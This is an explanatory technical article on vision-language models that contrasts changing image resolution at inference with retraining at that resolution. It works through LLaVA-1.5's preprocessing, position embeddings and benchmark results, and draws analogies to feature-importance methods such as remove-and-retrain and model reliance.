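# Changing image resolution at inference versus retraining a vision-language model at that resolution

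## Two experiments that are both called a resolution ablation

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It can describe a photograph, answer a question about a chart or transcribe a receipt. In most VLMs, an image encoder turns pixels into vectors, a connector carries the encoder's output into a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Before encoding, software resizes the image to dimensions the encoder can take. A small image loses detail and a large one takes more computation, so researchers often vary the size and measure the effect.

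A typical question is whether a model reads small text better at 448 pixels than at 336. Text is a sensible choice for this test. *Native Visual Understanding* (Niu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) separates benchmarks that need fine detail, such as reading digits, from those that need only the general content of a picture, such as recognising a dog. The paper's model gained from larger inputs mainly on the fine-detail benchmarks.

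The term "resolution ablation" can refer to either of two experiments. In an inference-time resize, the experimenter runs a finished model on the same test images at 336 and then at 448 pixels and compares the scores, without changing any weights. In retraining, the experimenter trains the model again on 448-pixel images and compares it with the version trained on 336-pixel images, so the comparison involves two sets of weights.

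In machine learning, an ablation is an experiment that removes or alters one part of a system to see what difference it makes. The word is used for changes to the input as well as changes to the model. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) run an "image ablation" that replaces every picture with noise and leaves the trained models unchanged. In *FastVLM*, Vasu, Faghri and colleagues (2024) use "ablations" for a series of runs that train a separate vision-language model for each combination of input resolution and language model.

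Studies of resolution split the same way. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) resizes test images to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer edge and runs 26 released models on them without modification. *VLM4VLA* (2026), a study of VLMs adapted to control robots, sets the input to 224, 512 or 768 pixels during training in its section on the "influence of image resolution". Either design can produce the same kind of plot of score against pixels. Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier scaling studies for changing the number of visual tokens by adding a learned compression module or retraining for each setting, which mixes the effect of more tokens with the effect of a different model.

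"Retraining" can also mean different things. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models*, adapt an existing model to a new size by updating only a few sets of parameters. Vasu and colleagues train the connector first and then tune every part of the model at the target size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, went from 224 to 336 pixels by swapping in a different image encoder and training the VLM with it. They label this step "Scale up resolution" in their results table. The score on GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes, rose from 50.3 to 51.4, but the encoder's weights also changed, not just the pixel count.

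### From pixels to an answer

LLaVA-1.5, built by Liu and colleagues, is the usual test bed for such experiments and has a simple design. Suppose someone gives it a photograph of a notice board and asks it to read the bottom line.

Preprocessing first converts the photograph to a square of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder, a vision transformer from the CLIP family, cuts the square into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector and passes all the vectors through 24 layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from the other patches to each patch's vector, so the vector for a patch that contains half a letter can also reflect the other half in the neighboring patch.

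What comes out is a grid of 576 vectors with 1,024 numbers each. The language model works with vectors of another width, so the connector has to convert them. In the first LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the connector was a single learned matrix:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \qquad Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the encoder's output and $W$ the matrix. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network in place of $W$. For one version of the model, *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports an input of 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and an output of 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The output vectors are the visual tokens, which stand for parts of the image in the language model's input. They go in front of the question, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes, and the language model then generates its answer one token at a time from the whole sequence. The language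 model has no other access to the image, so if the 576 vectors contain no information about the bottom line of the notice, any answer about that line is a guess.

The number of patches follows from the side of the square, $S$, and the side of a patch, $P$:

$$N = (S/P)^2$$

For 14-pixel patches, this gives the counts below. The last column applies to models that merge each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which LLaVA-1.5 does not do.

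| Pixels per side | Patch grid | Patches | Visual tokens after a 2×2 merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 64 |
| 336 | 24 × 24 | 576 | 144 |
| 448 | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 672 | 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 576 |

Increasing an image's side length from 336 to 448 pixels, or by a third, raises the patch count by 78 percent. Attention compares patches in pairs, and the number of pairs roughly triples.

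Suppose the original notice board file is 1,344 pixels square and its smallest letters are 24 pixels tall. At 336 pixels, the letters shrink to 6 pixels and each patch covers a 56-pixel square of the original. At 448, the letters are 8 pixels tall and each patch covers a 42-pixel square. The step to 448 therefore gives each letter more pixels and spreads the line of text over more patches, so a LLaVA-style model increases both the detail and the number of vectors that carry it.

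### Three quantities under one word

"Resolution" can mean the detail in the image file, the pixel size of the encoder's input, or the number of visual tokens that reach the language model. The three often change together, so papers can use one word for all of them, but each can change independently.

Enlarging an image file adds pixels but no information, so even the file's own pixel count doesn't measure its detail. Zhao and colleagues ran into this at their 2,048-pixel setting, where they had to enlarge many images from one benchmark.

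The number of visual tokens depends on a model's design as well as its input resolution. Vasu and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's encoder at 336 pixels with FastViT, an encoder that shrinks the image in stages, at 768 pixels. Both produce 576 visual tokens. After training, the FastViT model scored 62.3 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, against 59.2 for the LLaVA-1.5 encoder when they tuned that one as well. The encoders differ in design as well as input size, so the 3.1-point gap can't be attributed to resolution alone. A 448-pixel square image would become 1,024 visual tokens if every patch yielded one, but InternVL 2.5, an open VLM that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models*, compresses its encoder output by a factor of four, to 256 tokens.

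The distinction matters most for the easiest experiment, which is to shrink the image files and run the model again. The effect depends on the preprocessing. A model like LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to the same square, while a model with dynamic resolution keeps each image close to its input size, within set limits, so smaller images produce fewer tokens. The table shows how both kinds of model process the notice board image, assuming 14-pixel patches and a 2×2 merge for the dynamic model.

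| File side (px) | Letter height in the file (px) | Fixed 336-pixel square: letter height at encoder, tokens | Dynamic resolution: letter height at encoder, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,344 | 24 | 6 px, 576 | 24 px, 2,304 |
| 672 | 12 | 6 px, 576 | 12 px, 576 |
| 336 | 6 | 6 px, 576 | 6 px, 144 |
| 168 | 3 | 6 px but blurred, 576 | 3 px, 36 |

In the model that resizes every image to a fixed square, the first two reductions have almost no effect, because preprocessing would have discarded that detail anyway. Below 336 pixels, the letters lose detail and preprocessing enlarges them to their former height. The encoder's input size and the token count stay the same throughout. In the model with dynamic resolution, every reduction removes detail, encoder pixels and visual tokens together. A drop in score from 672 to 168 pixels would therefore reflect blur in the first model, but in the second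 it would reflect some mixture of lost detail, smaller letters and a sixteenfold cut in tokens.

### Ways to take in a larger image

The obvious way to give a model more pixels is to enlarge its fixed square input, for example from 336 to 448 pixels on a side, so that the encoder processes more patches. Liu and colleagues note that researchers who did this earlier usually had to fine-tune the model afterwards on a large set of image-text pairs, and that the resulting model still had a single fixed input size.

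One proposed alternative is tiling, which cuts a large image into squares of the size the encoder was trained on and encodes each one separately. The language model receives the tokens from all the tiles, usually with those from a shrunken copy of the whole image that shows the overall layout. In the comparison by Vasu and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, has 2,880 visual tokens at 672 pixels. That figure matches four tiles of 576 tokens plus 576 for the overview. A single 672-pixel square would yield 2,304 patches, so the overview accounts for the difference. Tiling also differs from encoding a single square in that patches in different tiles cannot attend to each other inside the encoder, even when a word crosses the border.

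A tiling model also needs a rule for choosing the grid, and that rule can keep the number of tiles the same when an experiment changes the image's size. InternVL 2.5 picks the grid whose proportions are closest to the image's and uses the image's area only to break ties. Zhao and colleagues allowed at most twelve tiles, and under that limit the only grid with proportions of exactly 3:2 is three tiles by two. A photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels and a thumbnail of 300 by 200 therefore each become six tiles and an overview, or 1,792 visual tokens. Across their benchmarks, raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left InternVL's tile count unchanged for 70.2 percent of questions.

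With dynamic resolution, the encoder takes the whole image at roughly its original size and shape instead of splitting it into tiles, and the token count increases with the pixel count in small steps. Qwen VLMs have worked this way since Qwen2-VL. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen's token counts grew by a factor of 34 to 88 over the same range of image sizes. The term "dynamic" is ambiguous because Chen and colleagues also use it for InternVL's tiling.

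Other designs include models that run a low-resolution and a high-resolution encoder side by side. In every design, preprocessing sets an internal image size, a tiling (if any) and a token grid for each image. Together these are the image's visual configuration. Two files with very different pixel counts can have the same configuration.

### How a model knows where a patch lies

Attention by itself ignores order. Shuffling the patches of the notice board would scramble the letters but leave the information each patch exchanges with the others unchanged. A transformer therefore needs a position encoding, a signal that marks where each patch lies.

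CLIP's encoder learns a table of vectors, one for each cell of the image grid, and adds each vector to the patch in that cell. At 336 pixels the table has 576 entries for patches. A 448-pixel image has 1,024 patches, so the encoder needs a larger table. Luo and colleagues create it by interpolation, stretching the 24 × 24 grid of vectors to 32 × 32 and filling in values between the learned ones.

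Rotary position embedding (RoPE) computes the position signal from coordinates. Attention scores the match between two patches by multiplying a "query" vector from one with a "key" vector from the other. RoPE first rotates pairs of numbers within these vectors by an angle proportional to position. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, the rotations are $m\theta$ and $n\theta$, and the product depends on position only through the difference $(m-n)\theta$. For images, some pairs rotate with the row and others with the column. The formula gives an angle for any coordinate, so the encoder will run on a grid of any size, though its weights may not work well at positions that were absent from training.

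### Mechanism and off-distribution

Many resolution studies examine a model's mechanism as well as its score, and whether that mechanism stays the same at another resolution. A mechanism is the internal computation by which a particular set of weights produces a behaviour. Suppose a VLM correctly reports that a sign reads "EXIT". The encoder may have assembled the letters into a word that the language model then copies out, or the language model may have pieced the word together from fragments in several visual tokens. The model may also have inferred the word from a green sign above a door, without using the letters. This last possibility is plausible because Lin and colleagues found that models still averaged over 95 percent on ordinary commonsense questions when the images were pure noise.

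The definition ties a mechanism to a particular set of weights. Resizing the image at inference leaves the weights unchanged, so the model's behavior at 448 pixels comes from those same weights. Retraining produces different weights, which may or may not perform the same computation.

An input is off-distribution when it is unlike what the weights were trained on, even if the photograph itself is ordinary. An activation, one of the internal vectors that a layer passes to the next, can be off-distribution in the same way. A model's training range is the set of image sizes, token counts and tile counts used in its training. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on images of 576 visual tokens in a 24 × 24 grid, so a 448-pixel version of the notice board falls outside its range. Luo and colleagues write that vision transformers often perform poorly at resolutions not used in training, and they found that LLaVA's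 performance degraded when they stretched the position table without further tuning.

A larger image can still be within a model's training distribution. Chen and colleagues trained InternVL 2.5 with a limit of 48 tiles, so the limit of twelve that Zhao and colleagues set was well within its training range. LLaVA-1.5 has to be retrained to bring the 448-pixel grid into its training range, and the model that then processes the notice has different weights.

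## Match the claim to the experiment that can support it

Luo and colleagues ran both experiments on LLaVA-1.5. At 336 pixels, its training resolution, the model scored 58.25 on TextVQA. When they gave it 448-pixel images, with the position table stretched to fit and no further training, it scored 56.61. After fine-tuning at 448 pixels, it scored 60.25. Someone could accurately describe one of these two experiments to support the claim that a higher resolution makes LLaVA worse at reading text, or the other to support the opposite claim.

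### Three effects of a change in resolution

Let $A(s,t)$ be the score of a model trained at resolution $s$ and tested at resolution $t$. A change from $s$ to $t$ then has three effects:

$$\text{inference effect} = A(s,t) - A(s,s)$$

$$\text{weight-change effect} = A(t,t) - A(s,t)$$

$$\text{matched retraining effect} = A(t,t) - A(s,s)$$

The inference effect compares the same weights on two sizes of image. The weight-change effect compares two sets of weights on the same images. The matched retraining effect changes both the images and the weights, and it is the sum of the other two, because $A(s,t)$ cancels:

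$$A(t,t) - A(s,s) = [A(s,t) - A(s,s)] + [A(t,t) - A(s,t)]$$

The inference effect can therefore be negative while the matched retraining effect is positive, if retraining raises the score by more than resizing lowered it. Luo and colleagues report examples of this for the step from 336 to 448 pixels. VQAv2 contains general questions about photographs, OKVQA contains questions that need outside knowledge, and MMBench contains multiple-choice questions on mixed skills, with a Chinese version (CN).

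| Benchmark | A(336,336) | A(336,448) | A(448,448) | Inference effect | Weight-change effect | Matched retraining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 78.53 | 77.82 | 80.19 | −0.71 | +2.37 | +1.66 |
| GQA | 61.98 | 61.29 | 63.87 | −0.69 | +2.58 | +1.89 |
| TextVQA | 58.25 | 56.61 | 60.25 | −1.64 | +3.64 | +2.00 |
| OKVQA | 47.95 | 47.38 | 47.60 | −0.57 | +0.22 | −0.35 |
| MMBench | 64.60 | 63.32 | 64.18 | −1.28 | +0.86 | −0.42 |
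| MMBench-CN | 58.76 | 57.73 | 58.16 | −1.03 | +0.43 | −0.60 |

The resize lowered the score on all six benchmarks. Fine-tuning more than made up the loss on VQAv2, GQA and TextVQA, but recovered only part of it on the other three. The table has one score per setting, so differences of half a point may be noise.

$A(t,t)$ also depends on how the researcher trains the model. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the position table, the connector and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the language model. Tuning all three gave a weight-change effect of +3.64 on TextVQA. Tuning only the connector and the adapters gave +1.45, tuning only the position table gave −3.17, and tuning only the connector gave −5.20. A researcher who had tuned only the connector would have concluded that training LLaVA at 448 pixels makes it worse at reading text.

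The starting score needs the same care, since the 448-pixel model has had more training than the original. Luo and colleagues checked this by giving the original the same extra fine-tuning at 336 pixels. Its TextVQA score barely changed, from 58.25 to 58.19, but its GQA score rose from 61.98 to 63.33. Extra training therefore accounts for 1.35 of the 1.89 points that the 448-pixel model gained on GQA, and for 0.80 of the 1.66 points it gained on VQAv2. Luo and colleagues conclude that the gains at 448 pixels come mainly from better perception and not from extra training, which their figures support for TextVQA but not for GQA.

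### Which experiment each claim needs

In the table below, a result is positive if it agrees with the claim. If the claim is that a model lacks an ability, a positive result is one where the model fails.

| Claim | Experiment | What a positive result supports | What a null result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This model depends on fine detail here" | Remove detail from the test images of one fixed model and keep its visual configuration constant | These weights use that detail on these questions, provided the degraded images are not too unlike the training images | These weights can answer these questions without it; other weights might still use it |
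| "This model lacks the ability" | Test the fixed model within its training range, with several image sizes, prompts and ways of scoring | These weights failed under every condition tried; the information may still be present inside the model | A single reliable success refutes the claim |
| "This architecture gains from resolution" | Train at both resolutions with the same data and amount of training, and compare $A(t,t)$ with $A(s,s)$ | This training recipe produces better models at the higher resolution | This recipe brings no gain; another might |
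| "Training at high resolution produces mechanism M" | Train several models at each resolution and look for M in all of them | Under this recipe, M appears more often or more strongly after high-resolution training | The search found no difference; M may occur in both groups or in a form the search missed |
| "M is what raises the score" | Disable M in the high-resolution model and see whether its advantage disappears | The model needs M for the gain | M merely accompanies the gain, or another route replaces it |

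The first two claims are about a particular set of weights, so retraining can't settle them. The next two are about what training produces, so testing them requires training new models. Testing the last claim requires retraining a model and then intervening on its internal activations.

Claims about an architecture often rest on comparisons that change more than the resolution. Liu and colleagues compare their 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 at 336 pixels with LLaVA-1.5-HD, a version at 448 pixels that also uses tiling. The HD version scored 62.5 on TextVQA against 61.3, and 64.7 on GQA against 63.3. The comparison supports the claim that the HD design as a whole does better, but it doesn't show how much of the 1.2-point gain on TextVQA came from the added pixels and how much from tiling.

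### Fixed weights and training recipes

Resizing images at inference tests how one set of weights handles a different resolution. LLaVA-1.5 lost 1.64 points on TextVQA at 448 pixels, but the fine-tuned version, with the same architecture, performed well on the same images. The resize test alone couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't measure how training on the larger grid would change the weights.

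Retraining tests a recipe, by which I mean the architecture, data, training schedule and choice of parameters to update.

It shows whether that recipe produces a better model, but not what limited the original. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 misreads the bottom line of the notice board at 336 pixels and a version retrained at 448 reads it correctly. At 6 pixels, the letters may have been too small to read with any weights. The original encoder may instead have captured them while the language model failed to use them. Or the extra training may have improved the model's reading at any resolution. All three would produce the same rise in the matched comparison, and the GQA result above is a real case where extra training accounted for most of the gain.

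A wrong answer is also weak evidence that the original model lacked the information. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) examines 253 questions on which a model had recognised the relevant text, and looks at which words rank highest on each visual token inside the model. The share of visual tokens with words from the correct answer in the top five peaked at 17 percent, both when the model answered correctly and when it answered wrongly. For other words from the same image, the peak was 4 percent. Correct and wrong responses differed later, at the position where the model produces its answer. The correct answer entered the top five there at some layer for 98 percent of correct responses and 68 percent of wrong ones. A higher resolution might not have corrected those wrong answers.

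The same finding shows how a researcher could misidentify a mechanism. The words on the visual tokens are just as common in incorrect responses as in correct ones, so a researcher who looked only at correct responses could easily mistake those words for the cause of the success.

A model can score poorly even when its answers are correct. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists five cases from its own experiments in which a model that was answering correctly scored at or near chance. In one, the scoring program looked for the token "green", but the model produced "Green" with a capital and a leading space. In another, a mismatch between two numbering schemes made four models score at chance. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its answers, so a scoring error like this could also be mistaken for an effect of changing the weights.

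### The same dispute over feature importance

Researchers had a similar argument about feature importance, the study of which inputs a trained model relies on. For an image classifier, an importance method ranks the pixels by how much they matter to the prediction. The quick way to check a ranking is to delete the top pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall because the model has never seen images full of grey holes, not because the deleted pixels mattered.

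Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called remove and retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the chosen pixels with an average colour in every training and test image, then trained five new classifiers from scratch for each setting. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, accuracy was 76.68 percent on clean images. When a random 90 percent of the pixels were replaced, accuracy was 0.5 percent without retraining and 63.53 percent after retraining. In the notation above, with clean images as $s$ and masked images as $t$, the inference effect is about −76 points and the matched retraining effect about −13. Three common importance methods seemed to work in the deletion test but did no better than random rankings after retraining.

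Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label:

$$x = \frac{az}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

The label $y$ depends on $z$, which the vector $a$ puts into only the first four of the sixteen features, while the noise $\eta$ enters all of them. Hooker and colleagues deleted the twelve uninformative features first. A fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, but retrained models lost none until the deletions reached the informative features. Hooker and colleagues count the fixed model's early loss as an error of the fixed-model test.

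On another reading of the formula, the twelve features contain nothing about $z$ but do reveal $\eta$, so a linear model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. The fixed model got worse without the twelve features because it was using them, so the deletion test was right about that model. Retrained models could do without them because four features are enough to separate $z$ from $\eta$, so retraining correctly showed that the data don't require them.

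Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model from the one whose explanation they set out to test. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't drop, the inputs may have been useless, or other inputs may have carried the same information.

Later critics focused on what the retrained model learns. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), it can learn to predict the class from the mask itself. If the method always masks the bird, for instance, the hole is bird-shaped. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trained model may not have used all the relevant information in its data. Retraining can pick up what the original model ignored, which keeps accuracy high and makes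 a good explanation look bad. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly distinguishes deletion, which measures a particular model, from ROAR, which measures a series of models and so reflects the dataset more.

Cai and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, keeping the top-ranked pixels and fine-tuning only the classifier's final layer. The frozen layers preserve most of the original computation while the final layer adapts to the altered images. A VLM has no exact equivalent, and updating only part of the model does not guarantee a fair test. When Luo and colleagues tuned only LLaVA's connector, the model did worse than with no tuning.

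Statisticians have also objected to testing fixed models on altered data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) criticize shuffling one variable across the rows of a dataset and measuring how much a trained model's performance drops. (This is Giles Hooker, not Sara Hooker of ROAR.) If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can produce records of pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate to cases it never saw in training. In their simulations with random forests and neural networks, shuffling overstated the importance of two strongly correlated variables, often ranking them above a variable with a larger true effect. They recommend several alternatives, including removing the variable and retraining the model.

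### One model's reliance and that of a class

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, separate the questions that the two sides were asking. Their model reliance describes a single fixed model $f$:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary expected error and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is its expected error after shuffling the variable of interest. A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means shuffling the variable doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $MR(f)$ among all models in a class whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's.

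Fisher and colleagues use a third term, algorithm reliance, for training once with a variable and once without it. They note that this compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the variable. The matched retraining effect has the same limitation.

Fisher and colleagues' main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They trained their own models to predict the score and measured how much those models relied on race and sex. Their reference model had a reliance of 1.09. Among all models that performed nearly as well, reliance ranged from 1.00, for a model that could ignore race and sex, to 1.56, for a model whose error rose by 56 percent without them. Algorithm reliance was 0.94, which is consistent with the other figures and means that the model trained without the two variables did slightly better.

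Two VLMs with the same score may depend on fine detail to different degrees. Resizing the input images for one model can't show how much this dependence varies across such models, and neither can retraining once. Computing the exact range for neural networks was still an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote, so a resolution study can only sample it by training several models and testing each one.

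### Where the analogy fails

Resizing an image changes several things at once. Taking LLaVA-1.5 from 336 to 448 pixels enlarges every letter, stretches the position-embedding table and raises the number of visual tokens, so a change in score reflects all three. $MR(f)$ measures reliance on a single variable, because shuffling the race column of a dataset leaves age and criminal record unchanged. A resize doesn't measure reliance on detail in that way. Blurring an image without changing its dimensions comes closer, since the token grid stays the same.

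Deleting pixels or shrinking an image removes information, so a drop in accuracy may reflect lost information, unfamiliar inputs or both. Enlarging the encoder's input avoids this ambiguity, because a 448-pixel version of a photograph contains at least as much detail as a 336-pixel version of the same file. When LLaVA's scores fell at 448 pixels, the cause had to be how the weights handled the larger input.

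One remedy from feature importance partly carries over to VLMs. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue that unrestricted shuffling is flawed because it leads to extrapolation errors. They propose a conditional form of model reliance, which Fisher and colleagues had already outlined. It shuffles a variable only among cases that match on the other variables, which avoids impossible cases such as pregnant men. The counterpart for a VLM is to vary image size only within the training range. This is possible with InternVL 2.5 but not with LLaVA-1.5, which has a single training grid.

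## Trace what a resize changes inside a trained model

LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.64 points lower on TextVQA when it ran on 448-pixel images instead of 336-pixel ones with the same weights. The larger image changes something at nearly every stage of the model. The table traces these changes for the notice board image, which is 1,344 pixels square with letters 24 pixels tall.

| Stage | At 336 pixels | At 448 pixels | What is new to LLaVA-1.5's weights |
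|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | One pixel for each 4×4 block of the file | One pixel for each 3×3 block | Very little; training photographs vary in sharpness |
| Patches | Each covers 56 file pixels; a letter is 0.43 patches tall | Each covers 42 file pixels; a letter is 0.57 patches tall | Little; training photographs include close-ups |
| Encoder positions | 24×24 learned vectors | 32×32 interpolated vectors | Nearly every position vector |
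| Encoder attention | 576 patches | 1,024 patches | The number of patches that share attention |
| Connector | 576 vectors | 1,024 vectors | Only the contents of the vectors |
| Language model | The patch below is 24 tokens later | The patch below is 32 tokens later | The layout and number of visual tokens |

### Pixels and patches

Resampling computes each new pixel from several pixels of the file. With simple averaging, a pen stroke three file pixels wide can fill a whole pixel at 448. At 336 it fills at most three quarters of a pixel, so that pixel comes out grey. Resizing software uses smoother filters, but the 336 version still loses more of the stroke.

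An enlargement can't add detail that the file lacks. *ResVision* (2026), a paper by the AllSpark Team on resizing and visual reasoning, states this limit as an inequality:

$$I(Y; U_s(G) \mid q) \le I(Y; G \mid q)$$

Here $G$ is the image, $U_s(G)$ is that image resized by a factor $s$, $q$ is the question and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ measures how much information the image contains about the answer, and resizing cannot increase it.

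Enlarging an image can still help a fixed model, because an encoder doesn't preserve everything in its input. Take a pattern of stripes, where one dark and one light stripe make a cycle. If the pattern has $f$ cycles per file pixel and a token covers $p$ file pixels before the resize, the number of cycles per token afterwards is

$$\nu = \frac{pf}{s}$$

The step from 336 to 448 pixels makes $s = 4/3$, so every pattern has a quarter fewer cycles per token.

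The AllSpark Team tested how much of such patterns survives in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a recent Qwen VLM. They compared the vectors that the encoder first projects from image patches with the final visual tokens. A linear readout could recover patterns of more than 16 cycles per token from the first vectors, but only up to 0.77 cycles per token from the final tokens. By that measure, a pattern with one cycle per token is too fine to recover, but enlarging the image by a third lowers it to 0.75, just within the limit. The limit applies to one model and one kind of readout, so LLaVA-1.5's may differ.

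The team also built a procedure that enlarges or shrinks each image according to how much fine detail it contains. It raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's average over 29 benchmarks from 71.96 to 74.72 without any training. LLaVA-1.5 could also gain from larger letters, but it would have to process them on a grid it was not trained on.

A resize also moves the patch borders relative to the picture. Suppose the bottom line of the notice lies 30 to 54 file pixels above the image's lower edge. At 336 pixels, the last row of patches covers the bottom 56 file pixels and contains the whole line. At 448, it covers the bottom 42, so the border cuts through the letters. When the AllSpark Team moved a fixed pattern from the centre of a token towards its border, the vectors from the first step changed sharply. The final tokens retained more of the pattern but still varied with its alignment. Over a large benchmark,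 these shifts should help some letters and hurt others, but in a case study of a single image, alignment alone could explain a changed answer.

### Position signals in the encoder

To stretch LLaVA-1.5's 24×24 table of position vectors to 32×32, number the old rows 0 to 23 and the new rows 0 to 31. A common convention lines up the outer edges of the two grids, which puts the centre of new row $i$ at this point in the old numbering:

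$$u(i) = (i + 0.5)\cdot\frac{24}{32} - 0.5 = 0.75i - 0.125$$

New row 1 falls at 0.625, between old rows 0 and 1, and is closer to row 1. Bilinear interpolation therefore gives old row 0 a weight of 0.375 and old row 1 a weight of 0.625. It treats columns the same way, and new column 2 falls at 1.375. The vector for new row 1, column 2 is then a blend of four old vectors:

$$P'_{1,2} = 0.234\,P_{0,1} + 0.141\,P_{0,2} + 0.391\,P_{1,1} + 0.234\,P_{1,2}$$

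With this method, only the four corner vectors carry over unchanged. The other 1,020 are blends that the encoder was not trained with. Bicubic interpolation, another common choice, blends up to sixteen old vectors instead of four.

Blending can shorten the vectors. If two neighbouring vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8 (an assumed figure), a blend with weights 0.375 and 0.625 is about 5 percent shorter than either, and a blend with weights 0.125 and 0.875 is about 2 percent shorter. The weights repeat every four rows, so the stretched table has a slight, regular variation in vector length that the original lacked. Neighbouring patches are also only three quarters of an old step apart, which could disturb an attention pattern that relies on the patch one step to the left. The stretched table still marks the top and centre of the image correctly.

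If an encoder with RoPE has trained only on 24×24 grids, rows 24 to 31 of a 32×32 grid are new to it. A pair of numbers that rotates quickly, say by one radian per row, goes round the full circle several times within 24 rows, so row 31 gives it a direction close to ones it had in training. A slow pair that rotates by 0.01 radians per row had angles from 0 to 0.23 in training, so its angle of 0.31 at row 31 is outside that range.

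RoPE makes attention depend on the difference between positions, so the number of unfamiliar differences matters more than the number of unfamiliar rows. On a 32×32 grid, about 14 percent of patch pairs lie more than 23 rows or columns apart. The rest have offsets that occurred in training. Multiplying all coordinates by 23/31 would bring every angle back into the trained range, but neighbouring patches would then be 0.74 of a step apart, much as in the stretched table.

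Models with native-resolution encoders avoid unfamiliar positions by training at many sizes. The *Ovis2.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a VLM that uses such an encoder, with RoPE in every block, instead of fixed-size tiles. Its designers dropped tiling because it can disrupt an image's global structure and fine detail.

Tiling avoids new positions inside the encoder, because each InternVL tile is 448 pixels square and uses the same 32×32 grid of positions, however many tiles an image has. But a resize can change the number of tiles and their order. If tiles are ordered row by row and each has 256 tokens, a tile comes 512 tokens after the one above it in a grid two tiles wide, and 1,280 tokens after it in a grid five tiles wide. A small change in an image's dimensions can change the tile grid, which can change the model's answer.

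With more tiles, each tile also shows a smaller part of the picture, and the encoder processes it without the surroundings. *RADIOv2.5* (Heinrich, Ranzinger and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by encoding the same images at several sizes, shrinking all the feature maps to the smallest one's dimensions and computing the variance across sizes. Lower variance means more consistent features. The paper's RADIOv2.5-L encoder had a variance of 0.165 when it processed each image whole and 0.369 when it processed the image in 384-pixel tiles. The tiled figure for SigLIP, an encoder that many VLMs use, was 0.623. The test used a small set of natural images, but both RADIOv2.5-L figures come from the same weights, so the difference between them comes from tiling.

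### The connector and the language model

LLaVA-1.5's connector applies the same small network to each vector separately. It works on 1,024 vectors as it does on 576, but the vectors themselves may be unusual. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, take an approximate description of encoder output from earlier work:

$$\text{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

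Here $f(x)$ depends only on the image, $g(E_{pos})$ is a fixed pattern that depends only on position, and $h$ mixes the two. In SigLIP2, the successor to SigLIP, the fixed pattern includes visible "holes" along the border of the feature map. A connector trained on a 24×24 grid has adapted to one such pattern, and stretching the position table gives it a different one. It is unknown whether this accounts for any of LLaVA-1.5's loss.

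The language model receives the image as a single row of tokens. Raising LLaVA-1.5's resolution from 336 to 448 pixels makes the question start 448 tokens later, which is an ordinary distance for a language model trained on long texts. But the resize also changes how the image is laid out in that row. The token for the patch directly below another is 24 places further on at 336 pixels and 32 places further on at 448. An attention head that had learned to attend to vertical neighbours at a distance of 24 would now attend to a patch eight columns to the left of the correct one.

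Some newer models give visual tokens row and column positions in the language model as well. In these models, cropping an image and enlarging the crop differs from resizing the whole image. According to *ResVision*, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next gives a crop its own coordinates, starting from zero. If a crop starts at row 200 and is enlarged to twice its original size, a point at row 300 of the full image moves to row 200 of the crop. The AllSpark Team asked the model to locate enlarged details in 50 scenes. It succeeded 72 percent of the time when it had the whole image beside the crop, but only 40 to 58 percent with the crop alone.

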